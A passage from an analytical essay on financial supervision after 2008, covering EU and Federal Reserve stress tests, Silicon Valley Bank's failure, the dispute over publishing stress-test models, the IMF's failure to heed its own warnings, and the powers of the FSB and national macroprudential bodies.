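The European Union tried to repeat the American success without a comparable promise. In July 2010 a committee of its national supervisors tested 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. That November the Irish government, which could no longer afford to support its banks, agreed a rescue programme of €85 billion with the EU and the IMF.

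The new European Banking Authority ran a second test in 2011, with a stricter definition of capital. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably, and three months later the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to break it up and guarantee its debts. Bankia of Spain also passed, and the Spanish government nationalised it in May 2012.

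Neither scenario included a default by a euro country such as Greece, which was what investors feared most at the time. In 2010 the banks even left out losses on government bonds they intended to keep, which were most of those they held. A test of capital also does not measure a bank's dependence on short-term loans, which was Dexia's immediate problem when its lenders stopped renewing them.

The supervisors also had a reason to be lenient, because without money ready to recapitalize the banks that failed the test, a harsh result could have started the panic it was supposed to prevent. The most useful part of the 2011 exercise was probably the data the authority published on each bank's holdings of government debt by country, which let analysts work out for themselves what a Greek default would cost.

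### The annual American tests and Silicon Valley Bank

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regular stress tests of large banks. The Federal Reserve now calculates most of the projected losses with its own models, using detailed data from the banks. The test is deliberately harsher in good times. In the scenario, unemployment has to peak at 10% or more, so it has to rise more when it starts lower. This partly corrects for the problem Crockett described in 2000, that risk looks smallest near the top of a boom.

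At first the Fed could stop a bank from paying dividends if its results were poor or its planning was weak. In 2020 it replaced this with the stress capital buffer, extra capital that each bank must hold on top of the basic minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

buffer = the larger of (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends) and 2.5%

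If a bank's ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. If the ratio falls by only 1 point, the buffer is the minimum of 2.5%. Large American banks have more than doubled their capital ratios since the crisis, from about 5% to 12% or more, and Barr attributes part of the increase to the tests. Other capital rules became stricter in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

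Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had assets of about $209 billion when it failed on 10 March 2023. The Fed had never stress-tested it. In 2018 Congress had raised the size at which annual tests were compulsory from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Fed decide how often to test banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose every two years, with a delay for banks that had just grown into the group. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but its first test would not have come until 2024.

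An earlier test would probably have missed the problem anyway. The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When the Fed raised rates in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity had unrealised losses of about $15 billion, almost as much as its capital. Accounting rules allowed the bank to leave these losses out of its capital ratio. In the Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates fell or stayed near zero, as they usually do in a recession. Falling rates make bonds more valuable. If the bonds in the worked example had gained 5% instead of losing 5%, that bank's ratio would have been 7.6% rather than 5.7%.

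Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors, most of whose money was above the limit for deposit insurance. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion. The Fed's capital stress tests do not simulate this kind of run.

In a review that Barr led, the Fed found that the bank had repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. When its model of interest-rate risk gave bad results, managers changed the assumptions to make the risk look smaller.

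The Fed has since examined other dangers, including a recession with high inflation and the failure of large non-bank firms, but these extra scenarios do not affect how much capital banks must hold. The scenario that does affect capital requirements still assumes falling interest rates. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks passed the test. It projected that they would lose more than $708 billion in total, but that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points.

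In 2024 the projected fall was 2.8 points. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the improvement since then to higher projected income, largely from higher long-term interest rates, rather than to lower losses. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) likewise found no improvement in loan quality. High rates therefore help banks in the test by raising their income, while much of the resulting loss in the value of old bonds is left out of the capital ratio. With a projected fall of 1.6 points, the test raises a bank's buffer above the 2.5% minimum only if its planned dividends exceed 0.9% of its risk-weighted assets.

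### Testing a whole market

The American tests still ignore the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble at once, as Barr (2025) notes in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He argues that the Fed should compensate by making its other assumptions cautious. That may lead banks to hold about the right amount of capital, but it cannot show where the contagion would start.

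The Bank of England went further in an exercise it completed in November 2024. One reason was the bond sell-off of September 2022, when British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell them as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further until the Bank stepped in to buy. No test of banks would have revealed this problem, because the sellers were not banks.

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and collects deposits from both. The Bank gave the firms the same scenario, ten days of severe market falls, and asked what they would do. It then compared their answers and ran a second round that accounted for how the firms' actions would affect each other.

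The comparison showed that some firms' plans were incompatible. Some funds expected to borrow more from their banks against government bonds, but the banks did not intend to lend that much to all of them in such a crisis. Many firms also planned to sell corporate bonds and too few planned to buy them, so trading in that market could stop. The government bond market held up better, partly because pension funds had kept more cash and borrowed less since 2022.

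Each of these plans looked sensible by itself, and only someone who could see both sides could tell that they clashed. The method relies on what firms say they would do, but in a real panic they might lend less and sell more than they said. It is also slow and limited in scope. The exercise took about a year and a half, and its ten-day scenario covered only a few British markets.

### Publishing the models

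The Fed had always disclosed its scenarios and a general description of its models, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result exactly. In December 2024 it announced that it would change this, and the same month associations representing the large banks sued it for more openness. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (Federal Reserve, 2025) invited comments on the models and on a plan to consult the public regularly. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that this froze the buffers at outdated levels.

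The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two tests. The Fed expects this to roughly halve the yearly changes in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

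Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues that public comments help the Fed find and correct faults in its models. Another argument is fairness, since the test can require a bank to hold billions more in capital, and it is hard to defend a binding requirement whose formula the bank isn't allowed to see. Banks also say they can plan better if their requirements don't jump from year to year.

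Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, compares full publication to handing out exam questions in advance. His best evidence is that in the late 2010s some banks bought cheap contracts that would pay out in a recession much like the Fed's scenario. These contracts reduced the banks' losses in the test by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would soon have had to renew them at prices they could not afford, so they would have lost the protection when they needed it.

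He expects more of this once banks know the models. A bank could move into assets whose risk the Fed underestimates, and if many banks do so, the test will have created a common exposure. Banks might also stop investing in their own risk models and copy the Fed's, which he calls a "model monoculture". He also thinks each round of comments will push capital down, because banks will object only to the parts of a model that make their requirements too high.

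The episode with the contracts shows that banks will try to game a test, but it is weaker evidence for secrecy than it seems. The banks gamed the test while the models were still mostly secret, because they only needed to know roughly what the scenario would look like, and supervisors eventually stopped them. Publishing the models would give banks more information to use, and Barr notes that the Fed acknowledged in its own proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

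The Fed changed its models at the same time, and Barr says that three of the new ones would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. According to the Fed's proposal, a new model of the banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because that model relies on estimates from the banking industry, which gives banks a reason to make their estimates optimistic.

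Barr cites OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as proof that a published model goes out of date. But the Fed is a much stronger agency than OFHEO was and only has to consult on important changes, so its models will probably go out of date more slowly. The case also weakens the argument that outsiders will find a model's faults, because every equation of OFHEO's model was public for years and the regulator still did not update it.

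The average of two tests is a better guide than the latest one if results go up and down at random, but it lags behind if risk is steadily rising. When a bank's projected loss goes from 2 points to 4, its requirement reflects a loss of only 3 for the first year. The Levy Economics Institute points out that averaging currently makes requirements slightly stricter, because recent results have been improving, but would slow the response once results get worse.

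Barr would rather separate the stress test from the capital requirement. The Fed would set buffers by an ordinary rule, high enough to keep total capital the same, and use the tests to look for weaknesses. It could then keep its models secret and change them freely. Barr admits that these buffers would match each bank's risks less closely. A test without consequences could also turn back into the annual ritual that Haldane described, in which banks run mild scenarios and nobody acts on the results. The Bank of England's 2024 exercise had no pass mark, so firms had little to gain from making themselves look safe. It suggests that the ritual can be avoided if the authority sets the scenario and compares the answers itself.

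## Why the institutions discounted their own warnings

Most of the IMF staff who reviewed the 2006 *Global Financial Stability Report* doubted its reassuring conclusion about banks, and the IMF published it anyway. Better data would not have helped much there, because the reviewers' existing doubts had not changed the text. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office sorted the reasons for the IMF's failure into four groups: analytical weaknesses, barriers between departments, poor incentives and political constraints. Officials in interviews and IMF staff in a survey named many of the same causes, though the office admitted it had judged their relative importance subjectively.

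### A shared belief in modern finance

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to consider an issue only within one set of unchallenged assumptions. Most IMF economists were macroeconomists, who study growth, inflation and employment in whole economies. The prevailing view among them was that market discipline would keep large financial firms out of serious trouble, and that rich countries with sophisticated markets were unlikely to have a crisis. Someone who believed this would see rapid growth in complex securities as progress.

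The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office also blamed confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what fits one's expectations. IMF staff expected a disorderly fall in the dollar, so they looked for signs of that and largely ignored evidence of other dangers. The office had consulted an advisory group of ten senior economists and officials, including William White, who had given many of the warnings from the Bank for International Settlements. According to the office's summary of their views, they thought the IMF should have paid more attention to Japan, a large rich country that had already been through a serious financial crisis.

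IMF staff were also reluctant to contradict the American and British authorities, who had more data on their banks and employed many highly qualified economists. The evaluators wrote that the staff were sometimes "in awe of" these authorities, and that this was perhaps a case of intellectual capture, in which monitors adopt the views of those they monitor. The advisory group was more definite and described the capture as complete.

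Deferring to people who know more is often sensible. But if the IMF called American banks sound mainly because the Federal Reserve did, a reader who saw both statements would mistake one opinion for two independent ones. Officials monitoring AI could easily defer to AI companies in the same way.

The IMF's choice of models made the problem worse. For policy discussions, the staff mostly used dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which represent an economy as households and firms that plan ahead and respond to random shocks. These models included only very crude versions of money and asset markets. An economist could use one to estimate how much less people would spend if their houses lost value, but not what would happen if banks stopped lending to each other. Olivier Blanchard, who became the IMF's chief economist in 2008, admitted in 2009 that until recently he had thought financial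 intermediation (the work of banks and other lenders) had "relatively little importance" for booms and recessions.

A simpler method would have been to compare what households, firms and banks owned with what they owed. The staff did too little of this, and their results were sometimes misleading because they valued assets at bubble prices. A family with a house priced at 300 and a mortgage of 240 appears to have 60 in equity, but it has none if the house is really worth only 240.

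### Departments that did not use each other's work

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* and its yearly reviews of individual countries came from different departments. In a survey for a separate evaluation of IMF research, almost half of the respondents in the country departments said they seldom or never used the stability report. The most common reason they gave was that it offered no insights about particular countries.

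That criticism of the report was partly fair, because its warnings were vague. But it meant that some IMF economists could write about the dangers of complex securities while those who advised the largest financial centres never raised them. The IMF's review process could have connected the two groups, but other departments usually received a draft late, when its authors had already made up their minds. The authors then changed little in response to comments. This probably explains why the reviewers' doubts in 2006 had so little effect.

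Financial specialists also had less standing than macroeconomists. The advisory group called their status second-class, and the IMF did not always send its most experienced financial specialists on missions to the largest financial centres. IMF reports rarely mentioned outside analysts who were warning about financial markets. The evaluators thought the staff probably knew of this work and attributed the omission to an insular culture.

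### Careers

Several senior staff members told the evaluators that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". They also saw that colleagues who went along with the accepted view faced no consequences when it turned out to be wrong. Rajan had described much the same incentives among fund managers.

Under such incentives, a warning can disappear without anyone suppressing it. Suppose an economist privately puts the chance of a banking crisis at 30%, while the accepted view at the IMF is 5%. To avoid trouble, she writes down 17.5%, halfway between the two. Her division chief moves the estimate halfway again, to about 11%, and a reviewer does the same, leaving about 8%. Each compromise looks reasonable, but the published figure is close to what the IMF would have said without her. Staff told the evaluators that views tended to "gravitate toward the middle".

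IMF economists who worked on large countries expected little support from management if they disagreed with the authorities there. They also changed jobs often, so teams were constantly learning about a country from scratch. Staff who worked on complex financial systems said they felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first mission. The IMF had three managing directors during the period, plus an acting one for three months, which weakened oversight of senior staff.

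People who missed a crisis have a motive for saying afterwards that they had doubts and were afraid to voice them. The survey on IMF research is somewhat better evidence, because it was not about blame for the crisis. A majority of the staff who responded said that their research and its conclusions had to agree with the IMF's views.

### Self-censorship

The governments the IMF most needed to warn were among its largest shareholders. Staff and management said that the United States had not openly pressed them to change what they wrote about it, but some other large rich countries did press for softer criticism. One staff member described the final meetings with a government as "really just negotiation sessions on language".

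Self-censorship seems to have mattered more. Many staff members believed they could criticise the largest shareholders only so far, and expected management to side with the government in any dispute. Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace the head or another member of a mission, and some requests may have had good reasons, but staff across the IMF knew about them. A government can therefore influence many reports without objecting to any of them.

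The evaluators concluded that political constraints had not been a major factor, with the possible exception of self-censorship. The advisory group agreed that there was no evidence of direct American pressure over the report on the United States, but said that major countries had put pressure on the IMF over its global reports and its reports on other countries. Members had also influenced what the IMF spent its time on. A 2007 decision on surveillance directed staff towards exchange rates, and in 2008 a programme of staff cuts took up senior officials' time during the crisis.

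Biagio Bossone, an economist who contributed to the evaluation, went further in a column for VoxEU. He argued that the United States had shaped how the IMF thought about finance, as well as its agenda. His main example is the American refusal to undergo the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which left the world's most important financial centre unexamined. The IMF later said it was not clear that an assessment would have found the subprime problem. Bossone compares this to Freudian denial, but the British case supports the IMF, because its assessors examined Britain in 2006 and found nothing alarming. American power can explain why the United States was not assessed, but not why the IMF found so little in the countries it did assess.

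### The staff's reply

IMF staff accepted most of the recommendations in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's report but disputed its explanation, groupthink. In a reply printed with the report, they wrote that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". If everyone at an institution holds the same mistaken view, calling this groupthink doesn't explain why they hold it. The staff said they had arguably considered contrarian views, weighed them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence, and judged wrongly. They thought the evaluators should have looked into this possibility.

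An institution needs new rules or new people if it refuses to listen to warnings, but better theories if it listens and then judges badly. Neither account fits the 2006 stability report very well, since most of its reviewers did not share its mistaken view. Late review and career incentives explain that case better, because they can keep doubts out of print even when many people share them.

The staff also questioned whether more diversity would have helped. Most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too, and the people the evaluators praised for foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This is a good argument against expecting much from a change in nationalities or job titles, but a weaker one against seeking out people with different assumptions. White, for example, had a theory of credit booms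 that few economists at the IMF shared.

The staff's third objection was to the advice to emphasise risks more often for systemically important countries. Missing fewer crises usually means raising more false alarms. The staff feared that economists would protect themselves by adding a "pro-forma recitation of risks" to every report, and that governments would stop paying attention.

In 2006 the Financial Stability Forum and the Bank of England both published lists that included several of the right dangers, and a longer list would hardly have changed anyone's mind. An institution can instead emphasize risks by choosing the one or two most serious, estimating the possible losses and telling governments what to do. But a false alarm is more embarrassing when the warning is that specific, so people who fear for their careers prefer the list.

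### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve did not face some of the IMF's difficulties. It did not answer to foreign governments, and it had excellent access to data and to bankers. Its main decision-making body, the Federal Open Market Committee, sets interest rates, and the Fed publishes transcripts of the committee's meetings after five years, so researchers can read what members said at the time instead of relying on what they remembered later.

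In *Seeing Like the Fed*, the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) used these transcripts to ask why the committee was so slow to recognise the crisis. They applied topic modelling to the meetings from 2000 to 2008, as an earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. For example, "foreclosure", "borrower" and "subprime" might form one topic, and "inflation", "prices" and "wages" another. The researchers then read the transcripts closely to check what the patterns meant.

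"Seeing Like the Fed" found that the language of macroeconomics dominated the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings throughout the period studied. Members discussed housing, subprime mortgages and the securities built from them as separate subjects, without connecting them into one story in which foreclosures reduce the value of the securities, the losses weaken the firms holding them, and those firms stop lending to everyone else. Even after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, members showed little recognition that a serious economic meltdown was under way.

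Fligstein and colleagues argue that macroeconomic theory made the connection hard to see. In a standard macroeconomic account, falling house prices matter because families spend less and builders build less, and a central bank can respond by cutting interest rates. The committee also tended to interpret uncomfortable facts favourably, treating whatever did not fit as marginal or normal. The researchers call this habit "positive asymmetry". Kroszner did the same when he reassured the Financial Stability Forum about subprime mortgages.

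Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*, studied the transcripts together with other Fed documents. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that committee members hardly used the abbreviations for two important instruments, collateralised debt obligations (securities made by repackaging loans) and credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against default), from 2004 to 2006. Their count jumped only in 2007, after the trouble had begun. They describe the Fed as aware of the dangers but largely unconcerned.

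Both studies have the same weakness. The committee's job was to set interest rates, so its members would have talked mostly about growth and inflation even if others at the Fed had been very worried about banks. A topic model can show that members discussed two subjects separately, but not why. Members also knew that the transcripts would become public and may have chosen their words accordingly.

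A researcher would need to compare the Fed with a similar body that thought differently to show that macroeconomics was the cause. The nearest example is the Bank for International Settlements, where White and Borio, also macroeconomists, saw the danger. That suggests the fault lay in the particular theory the Fed used rather than in macroeconomics generally. Fligstein and colleagues partly allow for this by arguing that every frame limits what people can understand, but its content determines which facts they miss.

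The Fed's record also weakens the political explanation of the IMF's failure, because the Fed had no powerful member governments to fear and still came to the same reassuring conclusion. This evidence is not fully independent, however, because the IMF had taken part of its view from the Fed.

### The Early Warning Exercise and other remedies

In 2008 the G20 asked the IMF and the body that became the FSB to look for dangers together. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) describes the result, a twice-yearly assessment of tail risks to the world economy. According to the IMF (2010), the exercise covers rich and emerging economies and combines formal analysis with experience, judgement and special databases. It aims to help prevent crises and limit their damage, not to predict when they will happen.

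The Vulnerability Exercise rates single countries, while the Early Warning Exercise covers unlikely but plausible events and what governments should do about them, beyond what the IMF's main forecast already requires. Focusing on unlikely events removes one reason for discounting a warning, because an economist can describe a crash that they think has a 5% probability without contradicting the institution's optimistic forecast. But a minister can accept the whole analysis and still do nothing, because the event is unlikely by definition.

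Lipsky (2010), then a senior IMF official, wrote in *Forewarned Is Forearmed* that the Early Warning Exercise should lead to earlier corrective action and better contingency plans, and called it "a work in progress". Brookings' *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* later argued that several problems had kept it from reaching its potential, in particular that the IMF and the FSB had not gained as much as they could from working together.

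The advisory group had wanted a more independent body to look for "out of the box" risks and challenge the accepted view. It proposed either a separate unit that reported to the IMF's management or temporary groups that could include outsiders. IMF staff replied that the Early Warning Exercise, which the IMF runs with the FSB, already did this. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the FSB consists largely of the finance ministries, central banks and regulators to whom the IMF had deferred.

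The staff were more open to hearing from outside dissenters. They suggested that the Executive Board invite eminent analysts to present contrarian views, and the advisory group proposed printing such views in the flagship reports. This would be easy and probably useful, although the institution could choose harmless critics. Rajan's case shows that hearing dissent is not enough, and critics would have more influence if the staff had to answer them in writing.

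The IMF made some changes to encourage candour and resisted others. Country teams began to circulate short policy notes so that other departments could comment earlier. But the staff opposed a rule requiring the department responsible for financial markets to approve country reports. They argued that another approval would increase the pressure to conform and that the next crisis might not be financial. They were also cautious about a proposal to record more disagreement in the official summaries of board meetings, whose purpose is to build consensus.

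The staff promised to speak frankly to powerful governments, at least in private when a public warning might frighten markets. A public warning about a weak bank can start a run on it, but outsiders cannot check whether the staff gave a private warning or how clear it was. The advisory group thought adverse market reactions were mostly a problem for smaller countries, so they are a poor reason to keep warnings about the United States private.

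Bossone doubted that any of these measures would work unless the Executive Board became independent enough to protect staff from member governments. The advisory group considered a simpler step, letting staff publish their reports without the board's endorsement. Its members were frustrated that others had made many of the same recommendations before, with little result. The evaluators listed earlier conclusions that were still relevant, going back 15 years.

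### Later evaluations of candour

Mühleisen (2026), in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, reports that the evaluation office's 2014 review of recurring problems again described career incentives that favoured conformity and staff who toned down their assessments of large economies. Because the review covered recurring problems, some of the behaviour it described may predate the reforms.

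*IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025), a more recent report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, covers the IMF's advice on taxes, spending and public debt from 2008 to 2023. It found that before the crisis the IMF had mainly worried about whether governments could sustain their debts, but afterwards it supported more public spending in recessions. The report credited new research and clear leadership, including strong and independent chief economists, with helping to overcome entrenched views.

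Staff were less willing to question the new belief. During the COVID-19 pandemic they largely avoided commenting on the size of governments' spending packages, even when some risked being larger than necessary. The evaluators also found that staff were occasionally late to warn about debt and inflation, and that their candour about how one country's policies affected others had varied over time. In some country reports it was unclear whether a policy was the staff's advice or what the government was already doing. The evaluators suggested that presenting several options could help protect staff from political pressure.

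These findings do not prove self-censorship. Early in the pandemic, nobody knew how large the shock would be, and spending too little might have done more harm than spending too much. But as before 2008, the staff supported a policy that most large governments favoured and said little about how it might go wrong. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's record, when the IMF's board discussed the evaluation in December 2025, it broadly supported clearer and more specific advice, but added that the IMF should remain a "trusted advisor". Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict when a government does not want to hear the advice.

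The IMF's country reports of 2026 were far more direct than its descriptions of the American financial sector in 2005. Mühleisen, a former IMF official, notes that the staff called American public finances "a growing global stability risk" and estimated that China's currency might be undervalued by 12 to 21%. But this is weaker evidence of frankness about finance, because the advisory group had found in 2010 that the IMF was already more willing to challenge governments on their budgets than on monetary and financial matters.

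None of those findings appeared in the managing director's speech before the 2026 spring meetings, the *World Economic Outlook* or the ministers' joint statement. Mühleisen accepts that all three mainly concern the world economy, but he thinks the IMF missed a chance to put its criticism where people would notice it. The same gap between detailed work and headline message existed before 2008, when the stability report contained warnings that the main outlook left out.

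The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office has not yet tested whether the reforms made the IMF more candid about banks and financial markets. Its newest evaluation, *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026), describes how the IMF began to include climate systematically in its surveillance after growing demand from members. Adding a topic that members ask for is easier than criticising members who don't want criticism. The office plans to evaluate the IMF's advice on monetary policy and its handling of political considerations (*Progress Report to the IMFC*, 2026). This work should come closer to testing whether the IMF has become more candid.

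The IMF also began a Comprehensive Surveillance Review in 2026, after criticism from its largest shareholder, and planned to finish it before its October meetings in Bangkok (Bretton Woods Committee, *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review*, 2026). Mühleisen proposed that the IMF's risk office regularly ask staff whether their messages reach the board and the public without being substantially weakened. The answers would be subjective, but repeated surveys could show whether self-censorship was rising or falling before the next crisis.

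## The Financial Stability Board and the powers to act on warnings

Before 2008, nobody was obliged to act on an official warning about the financial system. Since then, governments have promised to follow common standards, made in-depth assessments compulsory for the largest financial centres, and given some national authorities the power to issue orders. These powers mostly cover banks, but two of the worst market panics since 2008 began outside banking.

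### Warnings that obliged nobody

In the late 1990s the British government moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to the Financial Services Authority. The Bank still had to look for weaknesses in the whole financial system, but the law gave it no objectives or powers for this work, as John Gieve pointed out in *Seven Lessons From The Last Three Years* (2009). Gieve, who had been the deputy governor in charge of the work since January 2006, called financial stability "something of an orphan" at the Bank.

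The Bank could therefore only try to persuade banks. Its officials took their warnings to chief executives in London and New York, most of whom accepted the analysis and agreed that a correction was bound to come. But they trusted their risk models, which Gieve said were preparing them "for a shower not for a hurricane", and thought they could withstand it.

The bankers also had a commercial reason to carry on. A bank that leaves a boom early earns less than its competitors, and one of them may buy it. The most profitable plan is to stay until just before everyone else leaves, which cannot work for every bank. Better arguments would probably not have changed the bankers' behavior, because a banker could believe the warning and still lose out by being the only one to act on it.

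Gieve had some incentive to stress the limits on the Bank's powers. The Bank might not have used greater powers anyway, since making banks hold more capital was not among its priorities in April 2007.

International bodies had no more power to act. Membership of the Financial Stability Forum carried no obligations, and assessments under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) were voluntary. The United States, China, Argentina and Indonesia had not had one by September 2008. The G7 had wanted to make IMF loans depend on meeting financial standards, but developing countries blocked the plan. That left the hope that investors would reward countries that met the standards. According to Helleiner, the evidence that investors did so is mixed, and some countries adopted standards only on paper.

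Howard Davies, the first head of the Financial Services Authority and a member of the Forum for five years, recalls in *Why financial regulation is still failing* that countries did not want outsiders to interfere with their "sovereign right to oversee an unsound banking system". Svein Andresen, secretary general of both the Forum and its successor, said that the Forum had "failed miserably" to deal with dangers it knew about, as Risk.net reported in *FSB's predecessor 'failed miserably' ahead of crisis*. Between 2000 and 2007 the Forum's members had discussed complicated securitisations and the difficulty of winding up large financial firms, both of which made the crisis worse.

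### What members of the FSB promise

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which replaced the Forum in 2009, has 24 member countries and territories, as well as the European Union and the main international financial bodies. Under FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), a finding can lead to action in five steps:

1. A committee on vulnerabilities looks for dangers and proposes a response.
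2. The Plenary, made up of central bank governors, heads of regulators, deputy finance ministers and representatives of international bodies, decides whether to adopt it.
3. A specialist body, such as the Basel Committee for banks, writes an international standard. If no such body covers the subject, the FSB can write one.
4. Each government puts the standard into its own law or rules.
5. A committee on implementation checks what governments have done, partly through reviews in which members examine each other.

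FSB members commit to implementing the standards and undergoing the reviews, which the Financial Stability Forum never asked of them. But the charter states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations, and the FSB (2021) repeated in its procedural guidelines that its decisions are not binding. If a government skips the fourth step, the FSB can only report it.

The Plenary also decides by consensus. The largest economies have three seats each and the smallest have one, but a single determined member can hold up a decision, including one that criticises its own policies. However, governments are more likely to carry out decisions they have agreed to.

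Davies credits the FSB with speeding up the work of other regulators. The second Basel agreement on bank capital took more than ten years and the third took little more than two, though the shock of the crisis must also have helped. He still calls the FSB "a watchdog without teeth". Unlike the World Trade Organization, it has no treaty behind it, so nobody can penalise a country that ignores its standards. He thinks the FSB does as much as governments want it to. *Reforming the Global Architecture of Financial Regulation* (Knight, 2014) also describes problems that arise because no single agency is responsible for overseeing international finance.

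These limits matter more as the memory of the crisis fades. In 2025 the FSB began a review of how its members carry out agreed reforms, led by its former chair Randal Quarles, according to FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. In the foreword to its latest annual report, the FSB (2026) acknowledged that the review had found a slowdown and that members had still not fully implemented all the reforms, and it is now trying to find out why.

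The FSB can also warn governments directly. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned in August that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction, the same phrase the IMF had used in April 2007. Andrew Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so he can follow up such a warning in Britain, but elsewhere the recipients decide whether to act on it.

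### Compulsory assessments

In 2010 the IMF's board made financial stability assessments compulsory for 25 countries and territories with systemically important financial sectors. The IMF said these 25 accounted for almost 90% of the global financial system. In *Press Release No. 10/357*, John Lipsky, the IMF's second-in-command, said that more than three-quarters of members had already volunteered for an assessment, but that the crisis had shown the need for mandatory ones. The United States completed its first assessment that year.

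The IMF later changed how it chose the countries, giving more weight to links that could spread trouble from one financial sector to others. According to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*, the list grew to 29 countries in 2013 and 47 in 2021. India's securities regulator, SEBI, explains in *India* (2025) that 32 of the 47 need an assessment every five years and the other 15 every ten.

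A country on the list has to let the IMF examine its financial system, but it does not have to follow the advice. Governments have carried out most of the recommendations, though they had more difficulty with politically awkward ones. Even five years is a long time between assessments, as the growth of Iceland's banks before 2008 showed, so the IMF has to use its yearly Article IV consultations to catch changes in the meantime.

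### National bodies that can give orders

Governments have been more willing to give binding powers to their own authorities. The three best-known bodies differ widely in what they can do.

| Body | What it can order | What it can only recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Policy Committee (Britain) | It sets the countercyclical capital buffer and can direct the bank regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on mortgages | Anything else. The bank regulators must comply or explain why not |
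| European Systemic Risk Board (EU) | Nothing | Action by the EU, governments or regulators, which must act or explain why not |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (United States) | Supervision of a particular non-bank by the Federal Reserve | New rules by other regulators, which must adopt them or explain why not |

The British committee, at the Bank of England, has the strongest powers of the three. In 2014 it recommended that no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages be for 4.5 times the borrower's income or more, and the regulators put this into effect within months. The rule limits how many heavily indebted households there can be when a crash comes, whether or not anyone predicted it.

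The European board depends more on persuasion. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets. Three years later it judged that six of them had not done enough and moved from warnings to recommendations. A government that has to explain itself in writing cannot ignore the board the way banks could ignore the Bank of England before 2008, but it can still leave its policy unchanged.

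The American council brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators, with the Treasury Secretary as chair. It can designate a non-bank, such as an insurer, as a possible threat to the financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm and sets stricter standards for it. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the serving voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, as FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) explains. With ten voting members, at least seven must agree. The government of the day can block any designation through the Secretary, even if the other nine members support it.

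### Buffers and surcharges

Gieve explained in 2009 why interest rates were not enough to restrain a credit boom. He thought the Bank would have had to keep rates significantly higher for years, perhaps from 2002 or 2003, to contain the last one. That would have hurt exporters and everyone else who had nothing to do with the boom. He wanted a second tool that acted directly on lending.

The countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee designed in 2010, is such a tool. Its formula leaves regulators much room for judgement. By late 2018 Britain's Financial Policy Committee had raised the British rate to 1%, although the credit-to-GDP gap was far below zero and the formula suggested no buffer. The committee gave the gap little weight because the boom before 2008 had pushed up the trend against which it is measured. In December 2019 the committee decided that 2% should be the normal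 rate when risks were neither high nor low, so that banks would have capital to draw on even if nobody foresaw the next shock.

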